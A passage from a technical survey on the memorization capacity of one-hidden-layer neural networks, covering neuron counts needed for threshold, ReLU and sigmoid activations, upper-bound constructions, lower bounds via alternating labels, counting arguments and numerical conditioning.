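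Constantinescu and Popescu (2023), in *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks*, replace continuity with the weaker condition that the activation has a finite integral over every bounded interval. They also show that only polynomials of degree N − 2 or less need excluding. For a smooth activation, their proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose there are fixed numbers r_1, …, r_N, not all zero, such that Σ r_i φ(λs_i − θ) = 0 for all slopes λ and shifts θ.
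2. Differentiate n times with respect to λ and then set λ = 0. The result is φ⁽ⁿ⁾(−θ) Σ r_i s_iⁿ = 0, where φ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative.
3. Since φ is not a polynomial of degree N − 2 or less, each derivative up to order N − 1 is non-zero somewhere. Choosing θ accordingly gives Σ r_i s_iⁿ = 0 for every n from 0 to N − 1.
4. These N equations have a Vandermonde matrix, whose rows are successive powers of the s_i. It is invertible when the s_i all differ, so every r_i is zero, which contradicts the first step.

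If the activation is not smooth, Constantinescu and Popescu first average it over a very short window.

### Why a polynomial fails

If φ is a polynomial of degree r, then φ(w·x + b) is a polynomial in the coordinates of x with degree at most r, and so is any sum of such neurons. The polynomials of degree at most r in d variables form a space of dimension "d + r choose r", so a network of this kind cannot fit arbitrary labels on more points than that, however many neurons it has.

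For example, suppose the activation is φ(t) = t² and the inputs lie in the plane. Every network is then a combination of the six functions 1, x, y, x², xy and y², so networks can fit every labelling of at most six points. In 100 dimensions the limit is 5,151 points. Constantinescu and Popescu give a similar limit, but their formula is one too small because it leaves out the constant function.

By the previous theorem, degree N − 1 or more always works. This bound cannot be lowered, because a polynomial of degree r can fit arbitrary labels on at most r + 1 points on a line, so degree N − 2 or less fails for N such points.

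### Random hidden weights

*Extreme learning machine*, by Huang and colleagues, is based on a stronger theorem. If N neurons have an infinitely differentiable activation and their hidden weights are drawn from any continuous probability distribution, the hidden matrix is invertible with probability one.

The theorem fails for polynomials such as the identity, but it also fails for some functions that are not polynomials. One example is the function that is 0 for t ≤ 0 and e^(−1/t) for t > 0, which is bounded and infinitely differentiable. If the data are numbers between 0 and 1, the weights are also between 0 and 1, and the biases are between −3 and −2, then every neuron's input is negative and the hidden matrix is entirely zero.

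The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Huang and colleagues suppose that the columns lie in a smaller space, differentiate the resulting equation repeatedly, and obtain more equations than unknowns. They treat this as a contradiction, but such a system can still have a solution.

The conclusion does hold for analytic activations that are not polynomials. A function is analytic if it equals its Taylor series near every point, as the logistic function, tanh, the sine and the bell curve all do. The determinant of the hidden matrix is then an analytic function of the hidden weights and biases, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. The non-polynomial theorem rules out the first case, so random weights from any continuous distribution with a density give an invertible matrix with probability one. This explains why Sartori and Antsaklis's tests with tanh neurons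 succeeded although their general claim was wrong.

With other activations, a network with random hidden weights can still memorise the data if it has more neurons. Constantinescu and Popescu show that on the order of N log N random neurons are enough for a continuous activation that is not a low-degree polynomial, which improves on an earlier bound of N log² N for smooth activations. For ReLU, the constant factor has to depend on the data. Three points close together on a line can take arbitrary labels only if some neuron's hinge falls between the outer two, and few random hinges do. *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements* (2026) studies how many random neurons without biases are enough, with high probability, when the data points differ enough in direction.

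### Invertible but numerically useless

Computers round numbers, so a matrix that is barely invertible is of little use. The three logistic neurons above can easily produce one. If the labels stay at 5, −1 and 2 but the points move to 0, 0.1 and 0.2, with k = 1, all the entries of the hidden matrix lie between 0.45 and 0.55, and its determinant is about 8 × 10⁻⁹.

The matrix is still invertible, so an exact fit exists, with output weights of about 750,000, −1,420,000 and 677,000. If we round the neurons' outputs to four decimal places and keep these output weights, the network's output at the first point changes from 5 to about −48. In the earlier example with k = 5, the same rounding changes the network's outputs by less than 0.002.

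The logistic function is almost straight near its centre, so over such a short range the three neurons are nearly linear functions of the input. Two linear functions are enough to produce all the others, which makes the third neuron nearly redundant. The network must fit the bend in the labels using the tiny curvature that remains, so it needs enormous output weights.

*Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* (Hutter) describes a general version of this. For inputs on a line, N neurons with a smooth non-polynomial activation can approximate any polynomial of degree below N arbitrarily closely, and for any N labelled points, some such polynomial passes through them all. The method gives the neurons nearly equal slopes and takes differences between their outputs to recover successive powers of the input. Recovering higher powers requires dividing by higher powers of a very small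 number.

Large hidden weights avoid the problem in the example, but in principle they are unnecessary. The second part of the theorem in Pinkus's survey, which Tasdighi Kalat also presents, is that all the weight vectors can have length 1 unless the activation is "mean-periodic", meaning that combinations of its shifted copies cannot approximate every continuous function. The sine is one example. A continuous, non-constant, bounded activation with a limit on one side is never mean-periodic, so unit weights are always enough for the continuous activations in Huang and Babri's theorem. However, the output weights can become very large if the points are close together.

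Large output weights are partly unavoidable when points with different labels are close. If the hidden weight vectors have length 1 and the activation's slope never exceeds 1, each neuron's output changes by at most ε between two points ε apart. If their labels differ by 1, the absolute values of the output weights must add up to at least 1/ε. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) describes the smallest distance between data points as central to the theory of fitting data with fixed hidden weights.

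*Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves* (Ballarin, Gonon and Grigoryeva, 2026) proves that a hidden layer becomes ill-conditioned as it grows if its weights stay within a bounded region. The more neurons share the region, the closer some two of them must be, and two nearly identical neurons produce nearly identical outputs. The paper measures conditioning by the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average products of neuron outputs. This eigenvalue is zero when some neuron is redundant. With m neurons whose weights and biases fill a region of d + 1 dimensions, it is at most a constant times m^(−2/(d+1)). The bound applies to trained hidden weights as well as random ones.

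For 10,000 neurons and one-dimensional inputs, the factor m^(−2/(d+1)) is 1/10,000. In 100 dimensions it is about 0.83, so the bound gives almost no information there. The bound is only an upper limit, so the conditioning can be much worse.

A square hidden matrix may be a particularly bad choice for random features. *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices* (2021) finds that, for Gaussian data and random neurons based on sines and cosines, the matrix becomes ill-conditioned when the number of neurons equals the number of data points. With sufficiently more or fewer neurons, it can be well-conditioned without any correction. So although N neurons are enough for an exact fit in theory, a practical method that draws its hidden weights at random would do better with more.

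Huang and colleagues usually chose far fewer neurons than data points and accepted some error. They noted that the matrix in their equations "may tend to be singular in some applications" and recommended solving the equations by singular value decomposition, which works even when the matrix is not invertible. Ballarin and colleagues instead use ridge regression, which penalises large output weights. The penalty keeps the calculation stable, but the network no longer fits the labels exactly.

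## Sigmoid and other smooth activations with fewer than N neurons

Sigmoid networks seldom need one neuron per data point. For any N points, about N/2 sigmoid neurons can produce every two-class labelling and fit real-valued labels to any accuracy. For almost every set of N points in d dimensions, about 2N/d neurons with smooth activations can fit any real-valued labels exactly.

### Half as many neurons on any set of points

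Sontag worked out how many points m hidden neurons can fit wherever the points lie. His comparison includes threshold networks with direct connections, which add a term v·x to the output for input x.

| Hidden neurons | Points, any dichotomy | Points, any real labels to any accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| m thresholds | m + 1 | m + 1 |
| m thresholds and direct connections | 2m + 2 | m + 2 |
| m sigmoids | at least 2m | at least 2m − 1 |

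The last entry requires a continuous sigmoid. As with thresholds alone, none of the counts depends on the dimension, so it is enough to consider points on a line.

Along a line, the output of m threshold units is piecewise constant with m jumps, so it changes sign at most m times. It therefore cannot fit alternating labels on m + 2 points, which need m + 1 changes. Adding a direct connection from input to output gives each of the m + 1 constant pieces a slope, so the output can cross zero once on each piece and once at each jump. That allows 2m + 1 sign changes, enough for alternating labels on 2m + 2 points.

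The tilt helps much less with real-valued labels, because all the pieces share one slope. Once the thresholds are fixed, only the m jump heights, the constant and the slope can be adjusted, which leaves m + 2 parameters to fit all the labels.

A sigmoid can replace the direct connection. Its slope is non-zero at some t_0, and close to t_0 its graph is almost straight. For a small ε, the combination

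[φ(t_0 + εv·x) − φ(t_0)] / (εφ′(t_0))

is therefore close to v·x on all the data. The other m − 1 neurons get very large weights and behave like thresholds. The network then does what m − 1 thresholds with direct connections do, which covers 2(m − 1) + 2 = 2m points. An approximation is good enough here because a dichotomy only fixes the sign of the output.

The parity of three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, shows the two roles. Let t be the sum of the bits minus 1.5, and take

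f = 10 tanh(t/10) − tanh(10t).

The first neuron supplies the slope and the second supplies the jump. For sums of 0, 1, 2 and 3, f is about −0.49, 0.50, −0.50 and 0.49, so it is positive exactly when the parity is 1. In general, ⌈(n + 1)/2⌉ sigmoids can compute the parity of n bits. With thresholds, n neurons are enough. Sontag thought fewer would probably not be enough, but left the question open.

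Sontag omitted the proof for real labels to save space, but a remark on the case of two neurons suggests the following argument. With the points sorted along a line, one neuron supplies a slope steep enough that the labels minus this slope decrease from each point to the next. The other m − 1 neurons form a staircase with m flat steps and m − 1 transitions. The points alternate between steps and transitions, so 2m − 1 points fit. Because the adjusted labels are in order, the adjusted label of a point in a transition lies between those of its neighbours. A continuous sigmoid takes every value in between, so a small shift of the neuron produces the right one. A threshold neuron has no intermediate values, so it cannot fit a point in a transition this way.

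For 10,000 points, this means 5,000 sigmoids for dichotomies and 5,001 for real labels, compared with 9,999 thresholds for either.

A network of m hard-tanh neurons can memorise exactly 2m points under both standards. Each neuron has two corners, so along a line the output has at most 2m + 1 straight pieces. The two outer pieces are flat, so only 2m − 1 pieces can cross zero, but alternating labels on 2m + 1 points would need 2m crossings. Sontag conjectured that 2m is also close to the limit on dichotomies for the logistic function, although some artificial sigmoids have unlimited capacity.

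Extra dimensions should help sigmoids as they help thresholds. Sontag showed that, in the plane, m sigmoids shatter at least one set of 4m − 1 points, compared with 2m + 1 points for m thresholds. The proof relies on a fact about separating points of two colours with parallel lines, and this fact does not generalise to three dimensions. Sontag conjectured that sigmoids improve on Baum's count by a factor of at least two in every dimension.

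### Almost every data set

A network with about N/d neurons cannot memorise every data set, and Baum's construction assumes the points are in general position. Madden and Thrampoulidis instead assume the data are generic. A statement holds for generic data if all its exceptions satisfy a single equation g = 0, where g is an analytic function of the Nd coordinates of the N points in d dimensions and is not zero everywhere.

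The solutions of such an equation have measure zero, so data drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability zero. The solutions also form a closed set, so a data set outside it stays outside after any small enough change. Measure zero alone would be a weak guarantee for data on a computer, because computers store rational numbers and the rational points also have measure zero. A closed set of measure zero cannot contain all rational points, but it can contain many points of a coarse grid.

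Madden and Thrampoulidis prove that m neurons can fit any real labels on N generic data points in d dimensions if m is even and md is at least 2N. The activation must be analytic near at least one point and must not be a low-degree polynomial there. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, 200 neurons are enough.

In the other direction, if a network has a continuously differentiable activation and m(d + 2) < N, then for any N points there are real labels it cannot fit. The network has fewer weights than there are labels, so Sard's theorem, a result about differentiable maps, implies that the lists of outputs it can produce have zero volume among all lists of N numbers. In the example, 98 neurons have 9,996 weights, which is too few, so the minimum lies between 99 and 200. Madden and Thrampoulidis assume differentiability to exclude maps like Peano's curve, a continuous path that passes through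 every point of a square.

This argument does not apply to binary labels, because a set of zero volume can still contain every list of zeros and ones. *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters* (Sontag, 1997) showed that certain families of analytic functions with p parameters cannot shatter any sample in some open set of samples of 2p + 2 points. An open set has positive volume, so these failures are not limited to exceptional data.

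### From one good data set to nearly all

The proof that 2N/d neurons are enough starts with half of them. It considers how their N outputs respond to small changes in the hidden weights, which the Jacobian describes. In the row for point x_i, neuron j has the d entries of the vector

a_j φ′(w_j·x_i + b_j) x_i.

With m/2 neurons, the Jacobian has N rows and md/2 columns, so it has at least as many columns as rows. In the example, it is 10,000 by 10,000. The first step is to show that it has rank N for generic data and suitable hidden weights.

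It is enough to find one data set with this property, because the sum of the squares of the Jacobian's N-by-N minors is an analytic function of the data and weights. If this sum is non-zero for one choice of data and weights, it is zero only on an exceptional set.

In *When Expressivity Meets Trainability*, Zhang and colleagues found a case that simplifies the Jacobian. Madden and Thrampoulidis at first thought the proof was inconsistent, but after corresponding with Zhang and colleagues they concluded that the idea was right and explained it more clearly. Suppose d divides N, all biases are zero, and N/d of the points lie on each coordinate axis. Each point has only one non-zero coordinate, so its row of the Jacobian has only one non-zero entry per neuron. The Jacobian then separates into d blocks, one per axis, each with N/d rows and m/2 columns.

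Apart from scale factors, each block is the hidden matrix for N/d points on a line with φ′ as the activation. If φ is analytic and not a polynomial, the same is true of φ′, so almost any weights give each block rank N/d, as in the case of one neuron per point. The d blocks together have rank N.

Madden and Thrampoulidis give a different proof that expands the activation as a power series and works out the exact rank for generic data. Their proof also covers polynomials and functions that are analytic only near one point. An earlier result by Montanari and Zhong, which they cite, required extra logarithmic factors and held only with high probability over random data.

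### Two nearly equal copies

Write F(w) for the list of N outputs of the m/2 neurons with hidden weights w, keeping the output weights fixed. Let w_0 be hidden weights at which the Jacobian has rank N. Small changes to w_0 can then move the outputs in every direction. The constant rank theorem, a relative of the inverse function theorem, makes this exact: the outputs that nearby weights produce fill a small ball around F(w_0). For any list of labels y, there are therefore a number ε > 0 and weights w near w_0 such that

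F(w) = F(w_0) + ε(y − F(w_0)).

The labels themselves may be far outside the ball, but solving for y reaches them:

y = (1/ε) F(w) − ((1 − ε)/ε) F(w_0).

The right-hand side is a network with m neurons. Half of them have hidden weights w, and the output layer multiplies their results by 1/ε. The other half have hidden weights w_0, and their results are multiplied by −(1 − ε)/ε.

The smallest interesting example has two points in the plane and two tanh neurons. Let the points be (1,0) and (0,1), with labels 3 and 5. Take w_0 = (1,1), which gives tanh 1 ≈ 0.7616 at both points, and ε = 0.01. The first copy must then output about 0.7840 and 0.8040, which requires w ≈ (1.0556, 1.1098). The network is

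f(x, y) = 100 tanh(1.0556x + 1.1098y) − 99 tanh(x + y),

and it outputs 3 and 5, apart from rounding. If ε were 0.1, the first copy would have to output about 1.19 at (0,1), which tanh cannot do, so ε has to be small enough.

The derivative neuron for ReLU works the same way, except that linear equations give the exact change in the weights. For tanh, which is curved, they give only an approximate change. In the example, they give w ≈ (1.0533, 1.1009), which would produce outputs of 2.91 and 4.69. The constant rank theorem guarantees that a slightly different w removes the error entirely.

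Zhang and colleagues reached the count of 2N/d first, for random data and a narrower class of activations. Their network starts with pairs of neurons that have equal hidden weights and opposite output weights, so its output is zero everywhere. A small change to the hidden weights then makes the outputs proportional to the labels, and enlarging the output weights makes the outputs equal to the labels. The network can therefore fit the data exactly with hidden weights arbitrarily close to their initial values. Their theorem assumes that the activation is zero at zero and nowhere else, which is true of tanh. They also list the sigmoid and softplus, a smoothed ReLU, as examples, but the logistic sigmoid and softplus are never zero. The later theorem of Madden and Thrampoulidis covers both.

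*Size of Multilayer Networks for Exact Learning* (Elisseeff and Paugam-Moisy, 1996) had already used two copies in the same way, writing the labels as a multiple of F(w) − F(w_0). Its Jacobian also includes the output weights, so the network needs 2⌈N/(d + 1)⌉ neurons for one output, again 200 in the example. The activation is assumed to have a continuous derivative and finite limits on both sides, and its slope must decay fast enough for f′(at)/f′(t) to tend to zero whenever |a| > 1. The bell curve and sigmoids such as tanh meet these conditions, but thresholds and hard-tanh do not. Elisseeff and Paugam-Moisy only sketch the rank argument, and they note that the proof is not constructive enough to serve as a learning algorithm.

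### Where the factor of two comes from

The upper and lower bounds of Madden and Thrampoulidis differ by a factor of 2(1 + 2/d), or 2.04 in 100 dimensions. The proof uses only half of the free parameters to fit the labels, because the copy with weights w_0 is the same for every labelling and only cancels F(w_0).

The second copy would be unnecessary if some set of m/2 neurons had zero total output at every data point and a Jacobian of rank N. The labels would then be F(w)/ε, and about N/d neurons would be enough. Mirrored pairs produce zero output, but the two neurons in a pair have the same d columns in the Jacobian, up to sign. The whole matrix then has rank at most md/2, so mirroring does not reduce the number of neurons needed to about N/d.

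A similar gap remains for deeper networks. *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations* (Madden, 2024) considers networks with at least two hidden layers and one output. For large N, these networks need about √(2N) neurons, and 2√(2N) are enough. For a million points, that is roughly 1,400 and 2,800. The proof again doubles a layer, in this case the last hidden layer.

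Part of this gap comes from a loose lower bound. The number of weights between hidden layers is at most the total width of the odd-numbered layers times that of the even-numbered ones. With b hidden neurons, this product is at most b²/4. For large N and a fixed input dimension, nearly all the weights lie between hidden layers, so b must be at least about 2√N. For a million points, this minimum is about 2,000, which shrinks the gap to a factor of √2.

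Another saving is possible when a single-hidden-layer network has several outputs. For e real labels per point, Madden and Thrampoulidis use a separate network for each output, for a total of about 2Ne/d neurons. With 10,000 points, 100 dimensions and ten outputs, that is 2,000 neurons. Elisseeff and Paugam-Moisy state a bound of 2⌈Ne/(d + e)⌉, which gives 1,820 in the same case.

However, the outputs can all share the copy with weights w_0, because the same starting point works for every list of labels. Only the altered copies must be separate, so (e + 1)⌈N/d⌉ neurons are enough, or 1,100 in the example. Counting weights gives a minimum of 901 neurons. As the number of outputs approaches the number of dimensions, the advantage over using one neuron per point disappears. One neuron per point is then the better choice, and it works for any number of outputs.

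### Polynomials, splines and ReLU

The theorem of Madden and Thrampoulidis requires the activation to be analytic only near one point. In the proof, very small hidden weights keep every neuron's input close to that point, where the activation equals its Taylor series. If the series is infinite, the theorem applies for every N. The logistic function, tanh and GELU (another smoothed version of ReLU) all meet these conditions.

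If the activation is a polynomial near the chosen point, it must have enough terms. Each power k ≥ 1 with a non-zero coefficient contributes C(d + k − 1, k), the number of different products of k coordinates, and these contributions must add up to at least N. In 100 dimensions, the first power contributes 100, the second 5,050 and the third 171,700. A cubic activation therefore meets the condition for 100,000 points, but a quadratic one does not meet it even for 10,000.

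The same test applies to splines, which are made of polynomial pieces. ReLU is a spline with straight pieces, so only the first power counts, and it contributes d. The theorem therefore covers ReLU only when N is at most d. Madden and Thrampoulidis correctly list ReLU and the threshold among the practical activations that are analytic at a point, but the degree condition excludes ReLU when N is greater than d and excludes the threshold for every N. In his follow-up, Madden describes the earlier result as excluding low-degree polynomials and low-degree splines.

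The result excludes ReLU because of how it is proved. With tiny hidden weights and a bias away from the hinge, every ReLU neuron is linear on the whole data set, so the network is too. ReLU networks need hinges between the data points, and the construction that sorts points into groups of d + 1 places hinges there. That construction also uses 200 neurons for 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, provided the points are in general position.

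### Generic data and general position

General position is an explicit condition on the points and is the same for every activation. Results for generic data instead exclude an exceptional set that depends on the activation and the form of the network, and the equation for this set is usually too complicated to write out.

Neither condition implies the other. The points on the coordinate axes are far from general position, since the hyperplane where the first coordinate is zero contains every point on the other axes. Yet the Jacobian has rank N, so 2N/d neurons can fit any labels on those points.

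Conversely, the points (1,2), (−1,−2) and (3,1) are in general position, because no line contains all three. A tanh network without biases or an output constant gives opposite outputs at x and −x, so it cannot give both of the first two points the label 1, however many neurons it has. Adding biases removes this limitation. Elisseeff and Paugam-Moisy use a network without biases or an output constant, and assume general position without defining it. The hyperplane definition is too weak for their theorem, which needs at least a condition like Cover's that excludes opposite points.

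In practice, however, showing that a large data set avoids the exceptional set is easier than showing that it is in general position. Madden and Thrampoulidis suggest drawing random hidden weights for m/2 neurons, scaling them so that the Taylor series converges on all the data, and computing the rank of the Jacobian. If the rank is N, then m neurons can fit every labelling of these points. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, this requires computing the rank of only one 10,000 × 10,000 matrix.

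If the rank is lower, this proof does not apply, but the network may still be able to memorise the data. Rounding can also make the rank uncertain if the matrix is nearly singular. Zhang and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only if the hidden weights stay within a distance proportional to the Jacobian's smallest singular value. If the rank is barely sufficient, ε must therefore be small and the output weights very large.

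Pixels that are blank in every image increase the number of neurons this method needs, much as they do for general position. Their columns in the Jacobian are zero for every neuron, so if only r of the d pixels are ever nonblank, the method needs at least 2N/r neurons.

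## Lower bounds: why the neuron counts cannot fall much further

To prove that a given number of neurons is too few, one has to find points and labels that a network of that size cannot fit with any weights. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, the best lower bounds proved this way are in most cases close to the neuron counts that constructions have shown to be enough.

| Points | Labels | Activation | Some case needs at least | Always enough |
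|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any distinct points | Binary | Threshold | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Any distinct points | Binary | ReLU | 9,998 | 9,999 |
| General position | Binary | Threshold | 100 | 100 |
| General position | Real | Threshold | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| General position | Real | ReLU | 99 | 200 |
| Generic | Real | Smooth | 99 | 200 |
| Generic | Binary | Standard sigmoid | 50 | 200 |

### Alternating labels on a line

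For threshold neurons, Huang and Huang consider N points on a line, with neighbouring points labelled differently. Each neuron's hyperplane crosses the line at most once, so each neuron can produce at most one of the N − 1 label changes, and the network needs at least N − 1 neurons.

Yun and colleagues extend the argument to continuous activations made of p straight pieces, such as ReLU (p = 2) and hard-tanh (p = 3). They space the points equally along a line and label them alternately −1 and 1. Each neuron's output has at most p − 1 corners along the line, so the combined output of m neurons has at most (p − 1)m + 1 straight pieces.

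The output must rise in one gap and fall in the next, so each gap must contain a piece that slopes the right way. No piece can do this for two gaps, because it would also cover any gaps between them, and neighbouring gaps need opposite slopes. The network therefore needs at least N − 1 pieces. It has at most (p − 1)m + 1, so it fails whenever (p − 1)m + 2 is less than N.

For 10,000 points, this means at least 9,998 ReLUs or 4,999 hard-tanh neurons. Both numbers are slightly too low in general. For example, with three points the bound allows a single ReLU, but one ReLU only rises or only falls along a line, so it cannot fit the labels 0, 1, 0. For hard-tanh, counting sign changes instead of pieces gives the exact number, 5,000.

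The proof does not cover the logistic function, which has no straight pieces. It also does not apply to data in general position, because a line contains at most two such points when N is greater than d and d is at least 2.

### Alternating labels on the moment curve

For general position, a curve can take the place of the line. The moment curve consists of the points (t, t², …, t^d). A hyperplane w·x + b = 0 meets it where

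b + w_1 t + w_2 t² + … + w_d t^d = 0,

and a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. No hyperplane therefore contains more than d points of the curve, so any points chosen on it are in general position.

If the labels alternate along the curve, they change N − 1 times. A threshold neuron changes its output at most d times along the curve, so m neurons allow at most dm changes. The network therefore needs at least (N − 1)/d neurons.

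In the plane, the curve is the parabola y = x². If the points (0,0), (1,1), (2,4), (3,9) and (4,16) have labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the label changes four times along the curve. A network can fit these labels by adding the outputs of two neurons. Among the five points, the first neuron outputs 1 only at (1,1), where 2x − y ≥ 0.75, and the second outputs 1 only at (3,9), where 6x − y ≥ 8.75. Adding a sixth point (5,25) with label 1 creates a fifth change, which two neurons cannot fit.

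Kowalczyk, in *Counting function theorem for multi-layer networks*, proves that the limit is exact on this curve, where m threshold neurons realise a dichotomy if and only if its labels change at most dm times. Kowalczyk credits the example to a 1992 paper by Sakurai, whose title says that such networks store "no less n·h+1 examples but sometimes no more", where n is the dimension and h is the number of hidden neurons.

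Baum's strips reach the same number for any points in general position. Suppose N = dm + 1. If m is even, the smaller class has at most dm/2 points, which fit into m/2 strips. If m is odd, one neuron handles the d points on a face of the convex hull, and the remaining points form an even case. The exact worst-case count is therefore ⌈(N − 1)/d⌉, which is one lower than Baum's ⌈N/d⌉ when d divides N − 1 and equal to it otherwise.

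Slightly shifting the points on the moment curve does not remove the difficulty. Kowalczyk shows that the space of all N-point sets in general position splits into finitely many connected regions, and that the number of dichotomies a given threshold network can realise is constant within each region. Randomly drawn points fall in the moment curve's region with positive probability, though for large N that probability may be tiny.

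The alternating labelling is an extreme case. A random labelling of the same points changes in about half of the gaps, which suggests that it needs about N/(2d) neurons. With 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, 50 neurons allow 5,000 changes, enough for about 51% of all labellings. With 45 neurons, the share drops to about one in 10²³, by the kind of normal approximation that Orhan uses for a single neuron. Fitting every labelling therefore takes about twice as many neurons as fitting most of them.

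The curve gives almost no information about ReLU networks. Between hinges, a ReLU network's output along the curve is a polynomial in t of degree up to d, which can change sign up to d times without another neuron. In 100 dimensions, one ReLU has up to 100 hinges and 101 pieces on the curve, so this count allows up to 10,100 sign changes, while 10,000 points require at most 9,999.

### Real labels defeat small threshold networks everywhere

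With real labels, threshold networks need N − 1 neurons even when the points are in general position. As shown earlier, the output lists of a smaller network lie in finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces, so it misses almost every list of labels.

The same idea gives explicit labels that no smaller network can fit. The enlarged hidden matrix contains only zeros and ones, and its rank is less than N. Some integers r_1, …, r_N, not all zero, therefore make the corresponding combination of its rows vanish. Any labels the network fits must then satisfy

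r_1 y_1 + r_2 y_2 + … + r_N y_N = 0.

The square roots of different primes satisfy no such equation. If the labels are √2, √3, √5, √7 and so on, no threshold network with fewer than N − 1 hidden neurons can fit them, wherever the points lie.

Such a network also cannot come arbitrarily close to these labels, because a finite union of subspaces is closed and any list of labels outside it lies at a positive distance from it. The proof uses only the zeros and ones that reach the output layer, so even a deep threshold network needs N − 1 neurons in its last hidden layer to fit arbitrary real labels.

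The difficulty lies in the exact values of the labels. Huang and Huang also ask how many neurons a network needs when it only has to give all N points different outputs. Each point must then lie in its own region, and m hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into at most

"m choose 0" + "m choose 1" + … + "m choose d"

regions. In 100 dimensions, 14 hyperplanes can make 16,384 regions, so this argument requires only 14 neurons for 10,000 points with different labels.

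Even this small number may not be achievable if the points are badly placed. Three lines divide the plane into at most seven regions, only six of them unbounded. Huang and Huang prove that if each point is in its own region, the points' convex hull has at most as many corners as there are unbounded regions. Seven points on a circle are all corners of their hull, so three lines cannot put each of them in a separate region.

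### Counting dichotomies

The bounds for binary labels so far rely on awkward point sets. Cover's counting theorem leads to one that holds for every set, including the most favourable. In the form stated earlier, the theorem says that the number of dichotomies a single hyperplane can realise on N points in general position is

C(N, d) = 2 Σ "N − 1 choose i", with i running from 0 to d.

Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometric result to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who extended it to d dimensions.

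The proof, which Reed and Marks also present, adds one point at a time. Suppose N points are in place and a new point p arrives. Every old dichotomy extends to the larger set in at least one way, with p on whichever side it falls. It extends in both ways exactly when some hyperplane through p realises it, because a slight shift of that hyperplane puts p on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through p uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(N, d − 1) of the old dichotomies. Hence

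C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

The formula follows from this rule and the starting values C(1, d) = C(N, 0) = 2.

The corners of the square illustrate the rule. Lines realise all eight dichotomies of (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). Lines through the fourth corner, (1,1), realise six of these, all except the two that put (0,0) in one class and (1,0) and (0,1) in the other. The total for four corners is therefore 8 + 6 = 14, which matches the formula. Points not in general position never allow more dichotomies than the formula gives, because a tiny shift into general position preserves every separation.

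To apply the theorem to a network, note that C(N, d) is at most N^(d+1) when N is at least 2. This follows from the same recurrence. It means that a neuron with d input weights and a bias realises at most N^(d+1) dichotomies, one factor of N for each adjustable number. Once the hidden neurons' outputs are fixed, the output layer separates the points by a hyperplane in m dimensions, which allows at most N^(m+1) dichotomies. A network with W weights and biases in total therefore realises at most N^W of them. To realise all 2^N, it needs

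N^W ≥ 2^N, or W ≥ N / log₂N.

This is the bound in Baum's *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons*. For 10,000 points, log₂N is about 13.3, so the network needs at least 753 weights. In 100 dimensions, that requires at least eight neurons. Using the exact sums instead of powers of N raises the minimum to 13 neurons, still far below Baum's 100.

More careful counting cannot close this gap, because some point sets need fewer neurons than others of the same size. Kowalczyk cites a 1993 result by Sakurai that, when m and d are large, m threshold neurons can shatter some sets with about log₂m times as many points as the moment curve allows. The counting bound must hold for those sets too, so it cannot be as strong as the moment-curve bound, which has to hold only for the worst set.

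Baum's paper applies the same count to weights of limited precision. If each weight can take only g values, the network has at most g^W settings, so W must be at least N/log₂g. For 10,000 points, the network needs at least 10,000 one-bit weights or 1,250 eight-bit weights. Unlimited precision lowers the minimum only to 753, so Baum concludes that real-valued weights give only a logarithmic gain.

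With e binary outputs, the network must be able to produce 2^(Ne) labellings, and the minimum becomes Ne/log₂N weights. Baum's abstract gives this as Ne/(d log₂N) neurons, which ignores the output weights. For 2,000 outputs in the running example, that formula gives a minimum of more than 15,000 neurons, although 9,999 are enough for any number of outputs. Since each neuron has e output weights as well as d + 1 hidden ones, the divisor should be close to (d + e) log₂N. For 12 outputs, the corrected minimum is 80 neurons, a tenth of the 800 in Baum's construction.

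### Counting parameters

Fitting N arbitrary real labels should require N adjustable parameters. Madden and Thrampoulidis used Sard's theorem to prove this for continuously differentiable activations, and so obtained their minimum of about N/(d + 2) neurons.

ReLU has a corner, so Sard's theorem does not apply directly. Yang and Yang describe an alternative that uses Hausdorff dimension, which is also defined for irregular sets. On N fixed inputs, a ReLU network's outputs are continuous, piecewise polynomial functions of its P parameters. Over any bounded range of parameters, the outputs change at most in proportion to the change in the parameters. A map with this property cannot raise Hausdorff dimension, so the possible output lists form a set of dimension at most P. The lists of N labels between two given values form a set of dimension N, so a network that can fit all of them must have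 P at least N.

One parameter per ReLU neuron is redundant, because the hidden weights can absorb the size of the output weight, leaving only its sign. A network with m neurons and d inputs therefore has m(d + 1) + 1 effective parameters, so memorising N points requires m to be at least (N − 1)/(d + 1). The construction that sorts points into groups of d + 1 uses 2⌈N/(d + 1)⌉ ReLUs, so for points in general position the minimum is known to within a factor of about two.

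These bounds hold for every set of N distinct points, however favourable, but only for real labels.

Sontag's 1997 theorem covers binary labels. It shows that for certain analytic families with p parameters, there is a non-empty open set of samples, each of 2p + 2 points, that the family cannot shatter. Every non-empty open set of samples includes some in general position, so such a family needs at least (k − 1)/2 parameters to shatter all sets of k points in general position. Sontag also gives a slightly weaker version for piecewise-analytic functions.

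A dimension count suggests where 2p + 2 comes from. If the points form p + 1 tight pairs, and the two points in each pair have opposite labels, the function must cross zero inside every pair. In the limit as the pairs shrink, the function must equal zero at p + 1 chosen places, which gives p + 1 equations in p unknowns. For most choices of places, these equations have no solution.

A line in the plane, for example, has two degrees of freedom, its angle and its offset. It can pass between the points of two tight pairs, but no line can pass between the points of all three pairs if they are at the corners of a triangle.

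For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, Sontag's bound requires 5,000 parameters, or 50 sigmoid neurons. Sontag conjectured that sigmoids at least halve Baum's count. If that is right, 50 neurons is close to the minimum, and the known construction, with 200, uses about four times as many as necessary for binary labels.

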